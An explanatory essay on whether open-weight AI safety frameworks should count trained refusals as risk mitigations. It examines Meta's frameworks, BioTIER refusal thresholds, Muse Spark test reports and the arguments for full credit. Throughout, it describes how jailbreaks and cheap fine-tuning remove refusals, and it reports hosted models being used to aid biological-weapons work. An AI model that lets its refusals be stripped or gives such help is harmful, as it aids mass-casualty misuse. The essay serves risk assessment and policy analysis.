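# Whether safety frameworks for open-weight AI models should count trained refusals as risk mitigations

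## What refusal training does and what it means to count it as a mitigation

Companies that build large AI models train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help growing a dangerous pathogen or breaking into a power company's network. Many have also published safety frameworks, which set out how they will estimate a new model's potential for catastrophic harm and what they will do about it before release. When a model runs only on the company's servers, refusals are one of several protections. But some companies let anyone download their models, and whoever downloads one can retrain it to stop refusing, usually at little cost. Developers and researchers disagree about whether companies applying these frameworks should still lower their estimate of such a model's risk because it was trained to refuse.

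### Weights, and what publishing them allows

A language model is a very large file of numbers called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model turns inputs into useful outputs, and they store what the model has learned. Anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can run the model without involving the company that made it.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, the developer has published, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. A hosted model is one whose weights the developer keeps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes seven levels at which a company can share a model. At the most restrictive level, nobody outside the company can use it. At the next three, outsiders can use it through a chat application,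 use it through an API (an interface that lets other software send requests), or fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples) while the weights stay on the company's servers. At the remaining three, outsiders can download the weights, with or without the training code and data. Most of the models that people call "open source" come without the code and data, so "open-weight" is more accurate.

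Open weights let universities and small firms build on leading models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. They can adapt a model to a minority language, or run it on their own machines to keep sensitive data in-house. Outside researchers can also check the developer's claims. Bengio and colleagues think these benefits may outweigh the added risk where a model is not capable enough to be dangerous. That condition has become harder to assume, because they estimate that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones as of early 2026.

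A developer that releases a model's weights gives up control over the model after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August, which users were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but this does not remove copies on private disks or other sites.

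Patches run into the same difficulty. The developer of a hosted model can correct a fault for every user at once, but corrected open weights reach only the people who choose to install them, and anyone who benefits from the fault has reason not to. Once the weights are out, the developer also can't update the safety filters, revoke access, watch for patterns of misuse, or shut the system down (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). A company can release a closed model's weights later, but it can't undo the release.

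### What refusal training changes

Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous body of text, which gives it broad abilities and no particular tendency to refuse requests. They then train it further, and refusal training is the part of this second stage that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes the usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to imitate examples of the desired behaviour, including refusals to give bomb-making instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare different answers to the same question, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. In a newer variant, another AI system judges the answers against a written set of principles.

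Refusal training changes what the model is disposed to say. The model mostly keeps the chemistry, microbiology and computer security it picked up in pretraining, and the Frontier Model Forum states that current safety training modifies surface behaviour without altering the underlying capabilities. This is why further fine-tuning can undo refusal training, sometimes with only dozens of examples, and why a cleverly worded prompt (a "jailbreak") can sometimes get past a refusal with no change to the weights. Because capabilities and refusals are separate, developers can also give safety researchers a version with reduced refusal training to measure what the model is able to do. A version that does not refuse at all is called a refusal-free, or "helpful-only", model.

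Filters that screen requests and answers, and teams that monitor accounts for abuse, work outside the model without changing its weights. Removing hazardous material from the training data happens before refusal training and aims to keep the model from acquiring knowledge it would otherwise have to be trained to withhold.

### How a framework reaches a release decision

The research nonprofit METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and the first company adopted one that September. According to METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve developers had published one by December 2025. Zhang describes these documents as nested if-then commitments, in which the developer must apply specified safeguards if tests show that a model has crossed a defined threshold. Their details vary considerably, but the order of steps in Meta's *Advanced AI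 Scaling Framework* (2026) is representative enough to use as an example.

The developer starts with the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, such as the spread of biological weapons, and writes threat scenarios that describe how a given kind of actor could use a model towards one of them. In one scenario from Meta's earlier framework, small cells of people with low or moderate skill consistently carry out complex laboratory protocols. The developer then works out which capabilities a model would need to make each scenario feasible, and tests the new model for them.

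Meta typically runs these tests on a version of the model that does not yet have safety mitigations. The tests estimate pre-mitigation risk, the risk the model would pose with no safeguards, and two named executives use this estimate to assign the model a risk threshold. A threshold is a level of risk at which the framework requires mitigations or forbids release. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) had three thresholds. It permitted release at "moderate" and ruled it out at "high" unless mitigations brought the risk down.

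The developer then applies mitigations, checks that they work, and assesses residual risk, which is the risk that remains after counting those mitigations. Meta usually assesses this risk through another threat-modelling exercise, to judge how far the model would still contribute to a scenario with the mitigations in place. The executives then approve deployment, ask for more testing, or require further mitigations.

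Refusals can receive credit at the residual-risk step, where credit is the amount by which a safeguard lowers a framework's estimate of a model's risk. In principle, refusals should affect the estimate only at this step, but they can affect it earlier if a developer runs its capability tests on the version that refuses. A capable model that refuses then scores much like one that lacks the capability, so the supposedly pre-mitigation figure already includes credit that nobody has had to justify. A framework's wording can encourage this. Microsoft's, as quoted in METR's survey, places a model at the "low" level for weapons risk if, among other possibilities, it does not respond to the relevant queries. Google DeepMind avoids the problem by defining its critical capability levels as those at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures".

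### Full, partial and no credit

Suppose a developer scores catastrophic risk from 0 to 100 and will not release a model that scores above 20. Its new model, tested without refusals, scores 60, which the framework classes as high. As shipped, the model refuses 98 per cent of the dangerous requests in the developer's tests. There are no other safeguards. (The numbers are invented, and no developer has a scale this exact.)

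With full credit, the developer assumes that the refusal rate holds for everyone who might misuse the model. It cuts its risk estimate by 98 per cent, from 60 before mitigation to a residual risk of about 1, and releases the model. With no credit, the residual risk stays at 60, and the developer either withholds the model or looks for another way to make it safer.

Partial credit requires another number. A casual misuser would misuse a model as supplied but would not seek out or make a version without refusals. A determined misuser will spend time, money or skill to get one. Refusals work against the casual misuser only, so the developer has to estimate how much of the 60 points comes from such people. Write *P* for pre-mitigation risk, *r* for the refusal rate and *s* for the share of the risk that comes from casual misusers. Then:

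residual risk = *P* × (1 − *r* × *s*)

If casual misusers account for a third of the risk, the residual is about 40 and the developer does not release the model. If they account for four fifths, it is about 13 and the developer does. The decision changes when their share, *s*, is a little above two thirds. Full credit assumes that *s* equals 1, and no credit assumes that it equals 0, so the three answers use the same formula with different values of *s*, which the developer's capability tests do not measure. The release decision therefore depends on how much credit refusals get, even though the weights and test results are the same in every case.

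The formula somewhat overstates the benefit of refusals because it counts each refused request as harm averted, when a patient user can rephrase and try again. It is also more precise than actual practice. Meta (2025) conceded in a footnote that the science of evaluation could not yet provide definitive numbers for how much a model helps an attacker, and left the final assessment to senior decision-makers. When risk levels are described in words and a group judges them, a developer can give refusals credit without stating how much, and an outside reader may have trouble telling whether it gave any.

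Credit is separate from marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what is already possible with existing models and tools. A developer that finds its model no more dangerous than several others already available has a reason to start from a figure lower than 60, even if the model refuses nothing.

### Why the question is harder for open weights

People who might misuse a hosted model cannot access its weights. They can use only the version that refuses, and the developer also uses filters and account monitoring. If somebody finds a way round the refusals, the developer has some chance of noticing and can change the model the same day. But Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, that customers with fine-tuning access have overridden the guardrails of hosted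 models too. Still, testing a hosted model as deployed tests roughly what the public will use.

Publishing the weights removes most of that support. A developer can ship a filter alongside them, but Casper and colleagues say that users can trivially switch it off. Filtering the training data still works after release, because knowledge the developer kept out of the data is missing from every copy. Tse and colleagues explain this in their chapter on mitigation, so their conclusion that safety training is the only mitigation that continues to apply is slightly too strong. But where the developer has not filtered the data, the entire residual-risk estimate can depend on refusals, which the developer no longer controls after release.

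It is then no longer clear which model the estimate should describe. Tse and colleagues would judge a hosted model as the provider intends to run it, and an open-weight model by what a well-resourced outsider could extract from it through fine-tuning. When Meta announced its 2026 framework, it said the same standards apply to open, API and closed deployments. The two positions can both hold, since one standard can produce different residual risks for different kinds of release. But they are compatible only if the assessor decides whether "the model" means the file as published or the file as others will alter it.

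The share of casual misusers also changes over time. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and they worry about the few who are highly motivated. Tse and colleagues add that one capable team can remove the refusals and publish the modified model, which people without that skill can then download and run. In the example, *s* may be large on the day of release and much smaller a month later. A developer that overestimated *s* for a hosted model could add protections, but an estimate for open weights has to hold for as long as copies circulate. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to report residual risk for open-weight models with wider uncertainty.

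A safety framework can treat trained refusals in three ways. It can count them in full, on the view that the assessment should cover the model as the developer ships it. It can give them no credit and rate published weights by what the model can do once someone has removed the refusals. Or it can give them partial credit for the casual misuse they prevent, without lowering its rating of the risk from determined misusers.

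## What Meta's 2025 and 2026 frameworks say about refusals in released weights

Meta has written two safety frameworks that cover both the models whose weights it publishes and those it keeps on its own servers. The Frontier AI Framework dates from February 2025, and the Advanced AI Scaling Framework replaced it in April 2026. Neither specifies how much credit refusals should get once the weights are public. The 2025 framework is compatible with almost any answer, but the 2026 framework allows fewer, mainly because Meta now commits to considering people who retrain the model.

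### The framework of February 2025

In the 2025 framework, Meta said it intended to keep releasing models openly, partly because outsiders can then assess them independently, but it set risk thresholds that limited which models it would release. A model reached "high" if it gave significant uplift towards a threat scenario, meaning it made an attacker significantly better at the key tasks without enabling the whole scenario. Meta labelled this level "Do not release" and prescribed mitigations to reduce the risk to moderate. At "critical", where the model would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk, Meta would stop development.

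Whether Meta could publish the weights of a high-risk model therefore depended on which mitigations counted. Meta gave four examples: fine-tuning, misuse filtering with response protocols, sanctions screening and geogating (blocking users by country), and staged release to give the outside world time to prepare. It did not say which of them count for published weights, and most do little once weights are public. Filters don't control copies that people run privately, and a country block can slow downloads but can't stop someone elsewhere from sharing the file. A staged release eventually gives the same people the same model. Only fine-tuning changes the weights, so it is the only one of the four that every downloader receives, but a downloader can reverse it. Meta did not say that "fine-tuning" meant refusal training, though that is the natural reading in a list of mitigations.

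A passage on testing suggests a stricter policy. Meta wrote that it would test how robust the mitigations were on models it was not considering for external release, possibly through jailbreak attempts and red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. It made no matching commitment for models it planned to release, although the public can attack a released model far more freely. This difference makes sense if Meta expected to depend on mitigations only for models it kept on its own servers. Those models could still have many users, because Meta's definition of a closed deployment included its own products. On this reading, Meta would host a dangerous model but never publish it, and any model it did publish would have to be safe enough without refusals. Meta's statement that it "will not release the frontier AI externally" if evaluations put a model at "high" supports this reading, because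 it has no exception for mitigations.

Meta's table of thresholds puts a high-risk model under the label "Release" if mitigations have brought it down to moderate risk, and Meta did not limit this route to hosted models. It also said it would weigh both benefits and risks for any model below critical. Meta promised to check whether risks would stay within the thresholds under the planned kind of release, allowing for tools and scaffolding (software that helps a model carry out longer tasks) that a threat actor might add. An assessor who wanted to give refusals no credit could argue that this check should also cover retraining, but Meta did not mention retraining there.

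Meta's 2025 framework defined a full release as covering "pre-trained and/or fine-tuned versions" of a model, and the 2026 definition is almost the same. A pretrained version has not yet been through refusal training. If Meta published both versions, anybody who wanted a model without refusals could download the pretrained one. It would then make little sense to count refusals as a mitigation, even against people with no skill at retraining.

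The odd passage on testing makes the most sense if Meta meant to host dangerous models and publish only safe ones. But Meta never stated this as a policy, and an executive who counted refusals in published weights as a mitigation would not have broken any rule in the 2025 text.

### What the 2026 framework changed

According to the new framework's change log, Meta changed the measure for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", for critical-risk models from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and for models at moderate risk or lower from "Release" to "Deploy". The change for high-risk models is smaller than the labels suggest, because Meta's 2025 table also allowed release once mitigations had reduced a model's risk to moderate. The new framework adds that Meta must first define, implement and validate those mitigations. It also drops the unqualified statement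 that Meta will not release a high-risk model externally, which had been good evidence for the hosting-only reading.

Meta also changed what counts as dangerous. In 2025 a model was critical only if it was an "essential controlling factor" in a threat scenario. The main standard for both upper thresholds is now whether the model could "substantially contribute", which Meta defines as being a material factor. More models may therefore reach a level at which release depends on mitigations. The old framework also covered an outcome only if nobody could bring it about with existing tools and resources. Meta now leaves general-purpose AI out of that comparison, so an attack can stay in scope even if other companies' models already help with it. This makes it harder to justify publishing a model by arguing that its marginal risk is small.

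Meta assigns the threshold before mitigation, so refusals cannot lower it. Meta also commits to training any model whose weights it may publish in the relevant domain, to find the upper limit of what the model could do. This is close to a malicious fine-tuning test, in which a developer trains its own model towards harmful capability to estimate the worst case. Meta says it may also test a version without refusals.

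Meta's cybersecurity tests depend on the planned release. Meta assesses the base model for internal use, adds tools and scaffolding for its own apps and API, and adds fine-tuning if outsiders will be able to train the model. Before considering refusals, it could therefore rate the same model moderate for a hosted release and high for an open one. The difference would come entirely from what outsiders could do with the model.

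Meta considers refusals at the next stage. Its chapter on chemical and biological risks lists them as a mitigation, including both safety training and separate systems that block dangerous output. For each planned release, Meta will assess what level of refusal may be enough to "meaningfully reduce risk" in each threat scenario. If testing puts a model at high risk, Meta will not deploy it externally without strong additional evidence that the mitigations withstand attack well enough to bring the risk down to moderate. These provisions are not limited to hosted models, so the framework does not rule out counting refusals in released weights as a mitigation.

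The framework does specify which adversaries refusals must withstand. Meta says that when it evaluates mitigations, it will model "competent, incentivized adversaries" with the abilities that the release gives them. For a closed release, these adversaries can prompt the model and use the best available jailbreaks. For open weights, Meta "would additionally consider" people who can change the model's behaviour through continued training. Meta's commitment to test the robustness of mitigations is no longer limited to models it plans to keep in-house.

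This clause is hard to reconcile with giving refusals full credit. A competent and incentivised adversary would by definition try to remove them, so an assessor can't justify full credit by arguing that most users never will. Partial credit is easier to justify, since Meta also says that the attacks should be realistic for the threat scenario, and its scenarios range from small cells of low-skilled people to groups with extensive resources. Meta could decide that retraining is realistic for a well-funded group but not for a small cell, and credit refusals only in the small cell's scenario.

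The security requirements suggest a stricter rule. When Meta rates a model high, it must tighten access controls on the weights and protect them from tampering and theft. Publishing the weights would give everyone the access those controls are meant to prevent. Good refusals do not change the rating, so on a strict reading the controls would have to stay in place and Meta could never publish the weights of a high-risk model, however well it refused.

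Meta does not draw that conclusion. The same row of its table permits deployment with mitigations, and Meta defines deployment to include releasing weights openly. Elsewhere it describes the security measures as steps to complete before it can consider deploying a model, so they may apply only until then. The strict reading is possible, but someone at Meta who wanted to release a high-risk model's weights could reasonably dispute it.

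### The BioTIER acceptance test

Meta sets numerical targets for refusals in one illustrative example, which uses BioTIER, a set of 501 prompts from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The prompts cover regulated pathogens and toxins, research techniques that someone could repurpose to enhance or spread a pathogen, and knowledge that could help a person create a pandemic-capable agent. Meta would require a model above the moderate threshold to refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time, and at least 40 per cent of the time "against all adversarial attacks within a typical adversarial attack portfolio".

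Suppose Meta is deciding whether to publish the weights of a model that it has rated high. As shipped, the model responds safely to 95 per cent of the prompts. The figure falls to 60 per cent under hostile prompting and to 3 per cent after a little further training. (These figures are invented.) If Meta's portfolio of attacks contains only hostile prompts, the model passes, because it exceeds the required 80 per cent as shipped and the required 40 per cent under attack. If the portfolio includes further training, the model fails, because 3 per cent is far below 40. The result depends on which attacks Meta includes, and the framework does not list them.

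Whether a model passes can also depend on how Meta combines the results. Suppose the portfolio has four prompt attacks, each leaving 60 per cent safe responses, plus the retraining attack, which leaves 3 per cent. The average is 48.6 per cent, so the model passes if Meta applies the 40 per cent threshold to the average, even though retraining has almost eliminated its refusals. It fails if Meta requires 40 per cent against each attack separately. The phrase "against all adversarial attacks" suggests the separate test, which also makes more sense because an attacker will use whichever method works best.

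Forty per cent is also a low bar. A model that only just meets it gives unsafe answers to 60 per cent of dangerous requests under attack. If repeated attempts were independent, somebody who tried five times would get at least one unsafe answer about 99 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses one wording will often refuse a similar one, but an attacker who kept trying would still succeed much more often than one who tried once. Meta says it may raise the threshold where a model's capabilities or deployment context could increase the risk. Publishing the weights would be an obvious reason to raise it. In the invented case, though, raising the threshold from 40 to 60 per cent would make no difference unless the portfolio also included retraining.

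Whether the portfolio should include retraining depends on how the example relates to the clause on adversaries. That clause covers Meta's evaluation of mitigations in every risk domain, and it lists continued training specifically for open weights. Meta adds that it wants realistic threat scenarios "rather than a fixed enumeration of attack techniques". A portfolio without retraining, the easiest attack on published weights, would be hard to defend by that standard.

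The narrower reading can be defended. "Typical" may mean only the jailbreaks that testers commonly use, and Meta can consider an adversary without requiring the model to meet a set standard against one. It could measure the effect of retraining, discuss it in a report, and still approve the release on other grounds.

The broader reading is more convincing because the clause would otherwise have little effect. An assessor could consider the adversary, find that retraining cut safe responses to 3 per cent, and still pass the model on its prompt results alone. But Meta has not stated a minimum for refusals after retraining or said that a model must fail if its refusals don't survive.

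If the 40 per cent requirement applies after retraining, a model with ordinary refusal training is likely to fail, because a small amount of further training can undo it. Meta could then publish the weights of a high-risk model only if it had another mitigation that survived retraining. In practice refusals would receive no credit, even though the framework lists them as a mitigation. If the requirement covers only prompts, refusals would receive close to full credit, a position that Meta does not state anywhere. Meta could also set different requirements for different threat scenarios, which would amount to partial credit.

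Outsiders should be able to find out which approach Meta takes, because it promises to publish preparedness reports that list the attacks it used and justify the choice. Meta also promises to continue monitoring how well its mitigations work after deployment, which will be harder once the weights are public. In 2025 it listed better monitoring of released open-source models among its research aims. The 2026 list mentions monitoring models after deployment but doesn't single out open ones.

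### How Meta has applied the 2026 framework

Meta published its first report under the new framework, the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, on April 28, 2026. It covers Muse Spark, the closed model behind the Meta AI assistant. Meta concluded that without safeguards the model was high risk for chemical and biological weapons, because the company could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to a threat scenario.

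Part of the evidence came from tasks that Meta developed with Faculty, an outside firm, around obstacles that would normally stop an attacker. Experts wrote a scoring guide for each task, and Meta called a model "possibly enabling" on a task if it earned at least half the points. A version of Muse Spark without most of its refusals reached that level on 10 of 15 chemical tasks, 8 of 16 biological tasks and 12 of 13 operational tasks, such as planning an attack. The best of three unnamed open-weight models reached it on 8, 9 and 12. Meta rated Muse Spark high risk, though an advocate of publishing its weights could use this comparison to argue that its marginal risk was small.

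Meta's testers had to reduce refusals to get these results. Even the "helpful-only" version of Muse Spark refused fairly often, because Meta could not remove all the safety data from its training. The testers used one jailbreak strategy on all four models, and it cut refusals to a manageable level with no apparent loss of quality, though one open-weight model still refused many of the operational tasks. The jailbreak's success is weak evidence about how well the shipped version of Muse Spark would resist attack, because the tested version refused less to begin with. It is stronger evidence about the open-weight models, because the testers mostly got around their refusals without any retraining.

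To reduce the risk to moderate, Meta combined refusals with monitoring of users' behaviour over time and measures to deter persistent misuse. It withheld the full list of safeguards to avoid weakening them. Meta AI refused 98 per cent of the prompts on BioTIER, and more than 90 per cent under each of five prompt-based attacks, including a role-play persona and requests rewritten as poetry. These results are far above the 80 and 40 per cent in the framework's example. Two leading open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-R1, refused only 21 and 13 per cent of the prompts without any attack, so as shipped they would fail the example test.

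The 98 per cent figure is for the deployed assistant, which includes Meta's own system prompt and safeguards outside the model, so it does not measure what the weights would do alone on somebody else's computer. The testers also applied the same fixed attack templates to every prompt. In Meta's separate test of general harmful requests, an automated attacker that adapted over several turns of conversation succeeded against Muse Spark 44.6 per cent of the time. That test was not about biology, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the result is a reason not to treat fixed templates as the strongest attacks a model will face. Meta says it plans to look into adaptive attacks for chemical and biological requests too.

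Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of the assessment because it assumed that users would not have the weights. This follows the framework, under which Meta considers adversaries retraining the model only if the release makes that possible. The final rating of "moderate or lower" therefore applies to Muse Spark as a hosted assistant. Meta postponed a full assessment of novel biological weapons until a future deployment made it necessary, and said it would issue further reports if it released the model in a substantially different context.

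The cybersecurity rating depends less on how the model is released. Muse Spark completed none of ten simulated attacks that required it to move through several machines, and Meta rated its cyber risk moderate on capabilities alone, though it also reported the model's refusals of hacking requests. A similar finding could support an open release without any credit for refusals, provided it held up after Meta fine-tuned the model for hacking.

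Meta's reports on later versions of Muse Spark tie each assessment to what the particular release makes possible. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, from June 2026, covers a version with stronger reasoning. Meta carried over the original mitigations and rated its risk moderate or lower "when deployed within Meta AI". The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers the next version and describes tests chosen to match its "increased affordances", meaning the additional things it could do or access.

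Muse Wonder, which Meta offers through its API, received the same combination of ratings in October 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*, reports that Meta could not rule out high chemical and biological risk without safeguards, and judged the remaining risk moderate or lower with them. Meta can still change the safeguards on a model it serves through an API, so this case also does not show what it would do with published weights.

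In August 2026, Meta did publish the weights of a much smaller model, Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters and runs on a single consumer graphics card. According to The Indian Express, in *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026), Meta trained it on the outputs of a much larger model and released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people modify it freely. Meta said that before release it had evaluated the model against the standards for open weights in its safety framework. The model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, lists training to refuse harmful requests among the safety measures and rates chemical and biological risk as moderate.

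If that rating describes Muse Glimmer's risk before mitigation, Meta did not need to count the model's refusals as a mitigation. If it describes residual risk, Meta may have counted refusals that anyone can remove. The model's small size makes the first reading more likely, since a compact model trained to imitate a larger one is usually less capable. A model this small may also fall outside the framework's definition of frontier AI, which depends on dangerous capabilities or very large training computation. In that case, Meta's promise of a full preparedness report would not apply.

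Muse Spark 1.2 would be a harder case. On the day Meta released Muse Glimmer, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company would "soon" also publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which he called its latest foundation model, The Indian Express reported. Meta had rated the original Muse Spark high for chemical and biological risk before mitigation. If version 1.2 is at least as capable, Meta would probably have to rate it high too, and then show that its safeguards reduce the risk of an open release to moderate.

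The 2026 framework requires Meta to update a preparedness report promptly when changed circumstances materially alter its earlier assessment, and gives a move from closed deployment to open release as an example. In the updated assessment, Meta could no longer assume that users lack the weights. It would have to train the model in the dangerous domains, consider adversaries who can retrain it, and explain why the remaining mitigations were adequate without the monitoring and other safeguards that protect the hosted assistant. It is unclear whether Meta has since released the Muse Spark 1.2 weights or published an updated report for them.

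## The case for counting refusals in full

Counting refusals in full assumes that the released model's refusal rate holds for every user. No developer appears to have defended this assumption in writing as a general rule, but some have released models as though they accepted it. The usual arguments for open release could largely be used to defend it.

### Judging the model as shipped

The released model is a fixed file that the developer can test and outsiders can retest, but nobody could test every possible modified version. With enough money and data, somebody could train almost any model to do something dangerous that it could not do before, so an assessor who had to account for every possible modification could never approve a release. Most people will also use the model roughly as released.

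The size of the leading models supports counting refusals in full. Tse and colleagues observe that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they expect the risk to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. A developer might add that such actors can get what they want in other ways.

Setting a budget is a fairly simple answer to the worry about endless modifications. An assessor can ask what somebody could do to the model for a few thousand dollars and ignore changes that would cost as much as building a new one. Removing refusals usually fits within a small budget. Whoever first modifies a very large model bears the expense, since others can download the result.

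The way developers test their models is evidence that they have counted refusals in full. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that developers of leading open-weight models typically tested only the safety-trained, production-ready version before release. Alibaba reported that Qwen-2.5 had low rates of compliance with requests about crime, fraud and similar subjects. Meta said it had assessed its Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but did not publish the methods or results. As far as Dombrowski and colleagues could tell, neither company had tried to remove the refusals before testing. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations.

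These practices are weak evidence of what the developers believed. A company might test only the shipped version because it expects refusals to hold, because it thinks the model too weak to matter, or because nobody there considered retraining. But if its only evidence of low risk is that the model refuses, the company has in practice given refusals full credit. Testing only the shipped version is also less common than it was. OpenAI examined the tamper resistance of its gpt-oss models before releasing them in August 2025, according to Zhang, and Meta's 2026 framework commits the company to considering adversaries who retrain a model.

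### Hosted models can lose their refusals too

Developers of hosted models routinely count refusals as a mitigation, although users bypass them with jailbreaks and can sometimes remove them through a paid fine-tuning service. Defenders of counting refusals in full can argue that if imperfect refusals count for hosted models, they should also count for open-weight models.

The best evidence for this argument comes from *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), which cites experiments in which Qi and colleagues compromised the safety training of two models. One was Llama-2, an open-weight model, and the other was GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model they could reach only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Gomes concludes that any model whose provider offers fine-tuning has the same weakness, which includes most commercial models, and that restricting open weights would not remove it. Hosted models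 also fail in actual use. *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (CBS News, 2026) mentions a revelation in September of that year that people had used Anthropic's hosted model, Claude, in ways that could support work on biological weapons.

The reply is that a host has other controls besides refusals, which a developer gives up by publishing the weights. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, accept that attackers have removed a closed model's protections through its fine-tuning service, but argue that the provider can detect such misuse and revoke access. A developer can do neither once it has published the weights.

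Refusals also make monitoring work better. Suppose, using invented figures, that each dangerous request to a hosted model carries an independent 20 per cent chance that the company notices and bans the user. If the model answers the first request, the user has an 80 per cent chance of escaping notice. If refusals force the user to try ten different wordings, that chance falls to about 11 per cent. On a private computer, the same ten attempts take a few minutes and nobody is watching. The same refusal rate can therefore deserve much more credit in a hosted model than in one run privately.

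Tse and colleagues accept this difference, even though Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind their framework, develops open-weight models. They write that risk thresholds can be higher for hosted models because safeguards and restricted access reduce the risk, and that open-weight developers should set their capability triggers more conservatively.

The comparison does expose a weakness in how companies assess hosted models. A provider may fail to detect misuse that it could detect, and a company that sells fine-tuning without checking what customers do with it has given up much of the advantage of hosting. To be consistent, that company should claim less credit for its own refusals, but this is no reason to give more credit to refusals in open-weight models.

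### Whoever removes the refusals is responsible

A second defence is that the person who removes a safeguard should answer for the consequences. The developer released a model trained to refuse to help with weapons, and somebody else deliberately changed it. On this view, the developer's assessment should cover only what the developer made.

The law partly supports this argument. Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, as Gomes describes it, a company that substantially modifies a product counts as its manufacturer and is liable for its defects. A business therefore has reason to be careful about selling a service built on a model without refusals. Evidence that someone deliberately removed the refusals may also help a prosecutor prove intent.

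Safety frameworks are used to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, and that likelihood is no lower when someone other than the developer would be to blame. If a group used a modified model to build a biological weapon, the number of victims would be the same whether a court held the group, the modifier or the developer responsible.

A better version of the argument is that legal responsibility could lower the risk by deterring people. But it deters a company with assets and a reputation much more than somebody planning mass murder, who already faces the heaviest penalties available. Gomes acknowledges that liability does not address non-commercial misuse, and the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who uploads a stripped copy for free may therefore not be liable under it. European guidelines on general-purpose AI give modifiers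 a provider's obligations only if they change a model significantly, and Gomes points out that removing guardrails takes too little computing power to count as a significant change. Where the law does deter people, the assessor should credit the law, and should have some evidence of how many people it deters.

Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can accidentally erode a model's safety training, so refusals can be weakened without anyone being to blame. Dombrowski and colleagues describe how a well-meaning developer could adapt a model for a legitimate task, weaken its refusals without noticing, and publish the result, which a malicious user could then find. They think responsible developers should make safeguards that withstand foreseeable accidents as well as attacks. By that standard, the original developer is still responsible for planning for the removal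 of refusals, even if it is not responsible for removing them.

### Comparable models without refusals already exist

Many models that do not refuse are already available. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. If one of these is as capable as a new release, someone intent on misuse gains little from the new model, even if someone removes its refusals.

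This is often a sound argument for release, and gpt-oss-120b is an example. Zhang reports that on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk, it scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. The best models on the test were within five points of OpenAI's estimate of human expert performance. Two open-weight models that people could already download, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well as gpt-oss-120b. So although its score alone might look like a reason to withhold the weights, on this one test the release added little to what was available.

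The argument would hold even if gpt-oss refused nothing. In the earlier example, a developer's model scored 60 for catastrophic risk before mitigation. Suppose the most dangerous open-weight model already in circulation scores 57 with its refusals removed. Releasing the developer's model then adds about 3 points of risk, with or without refusal training. The developer may have good grounds to publish, but it should record them as low marginal risk and leave the model's pre-mitigation score at 60.

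Stripped rivals also make the new model's refusals less valuable. Anyone the new model refuses can take the same request to the older one, so the refusals can prevent at most the extra 3 points. A developer that cites stripped models to show that its release changes little cannot also claim that its own refusals stop people from getting dangerous help.

The argument weakens as a release moves ahead of other open models. If the new model scored 75 and its closest open rival scored 57 with its refusals removed, people who wanted the extra 18 points of capability could get them only by removing the new model's refusals. Equally capable closed models would not support the argument, because their hosts still monitor them. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July 2026, surprised Silicon Valley by approaching the performance of the leading American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic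 CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The developer of such a model may have no comparable open model to cite.

Each release also raises the baseline for the next. If ten developers each add 3 points, one after another, the risk from available models rises by 30 points, even though each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small. Meta's 2026 framework guards against this by excluding general-purpose AI from its baseline tools.

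### What advocates of openness say about refusals

*The Open-Weight Paradox* is mainly about access. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative may move risk elsewhere. People would turn to informal channels and providers outside Western regulation, and countries without the hardware to train their own models would become more dependent on foreign cloud companies. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer specialised AI chips.

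The evidence for displacement is indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. These cases show that people evade restrictions on useful technology, but they provide little evidence about whether someone seeking help with a weapon would find an equally capable model if a developer withheld one.

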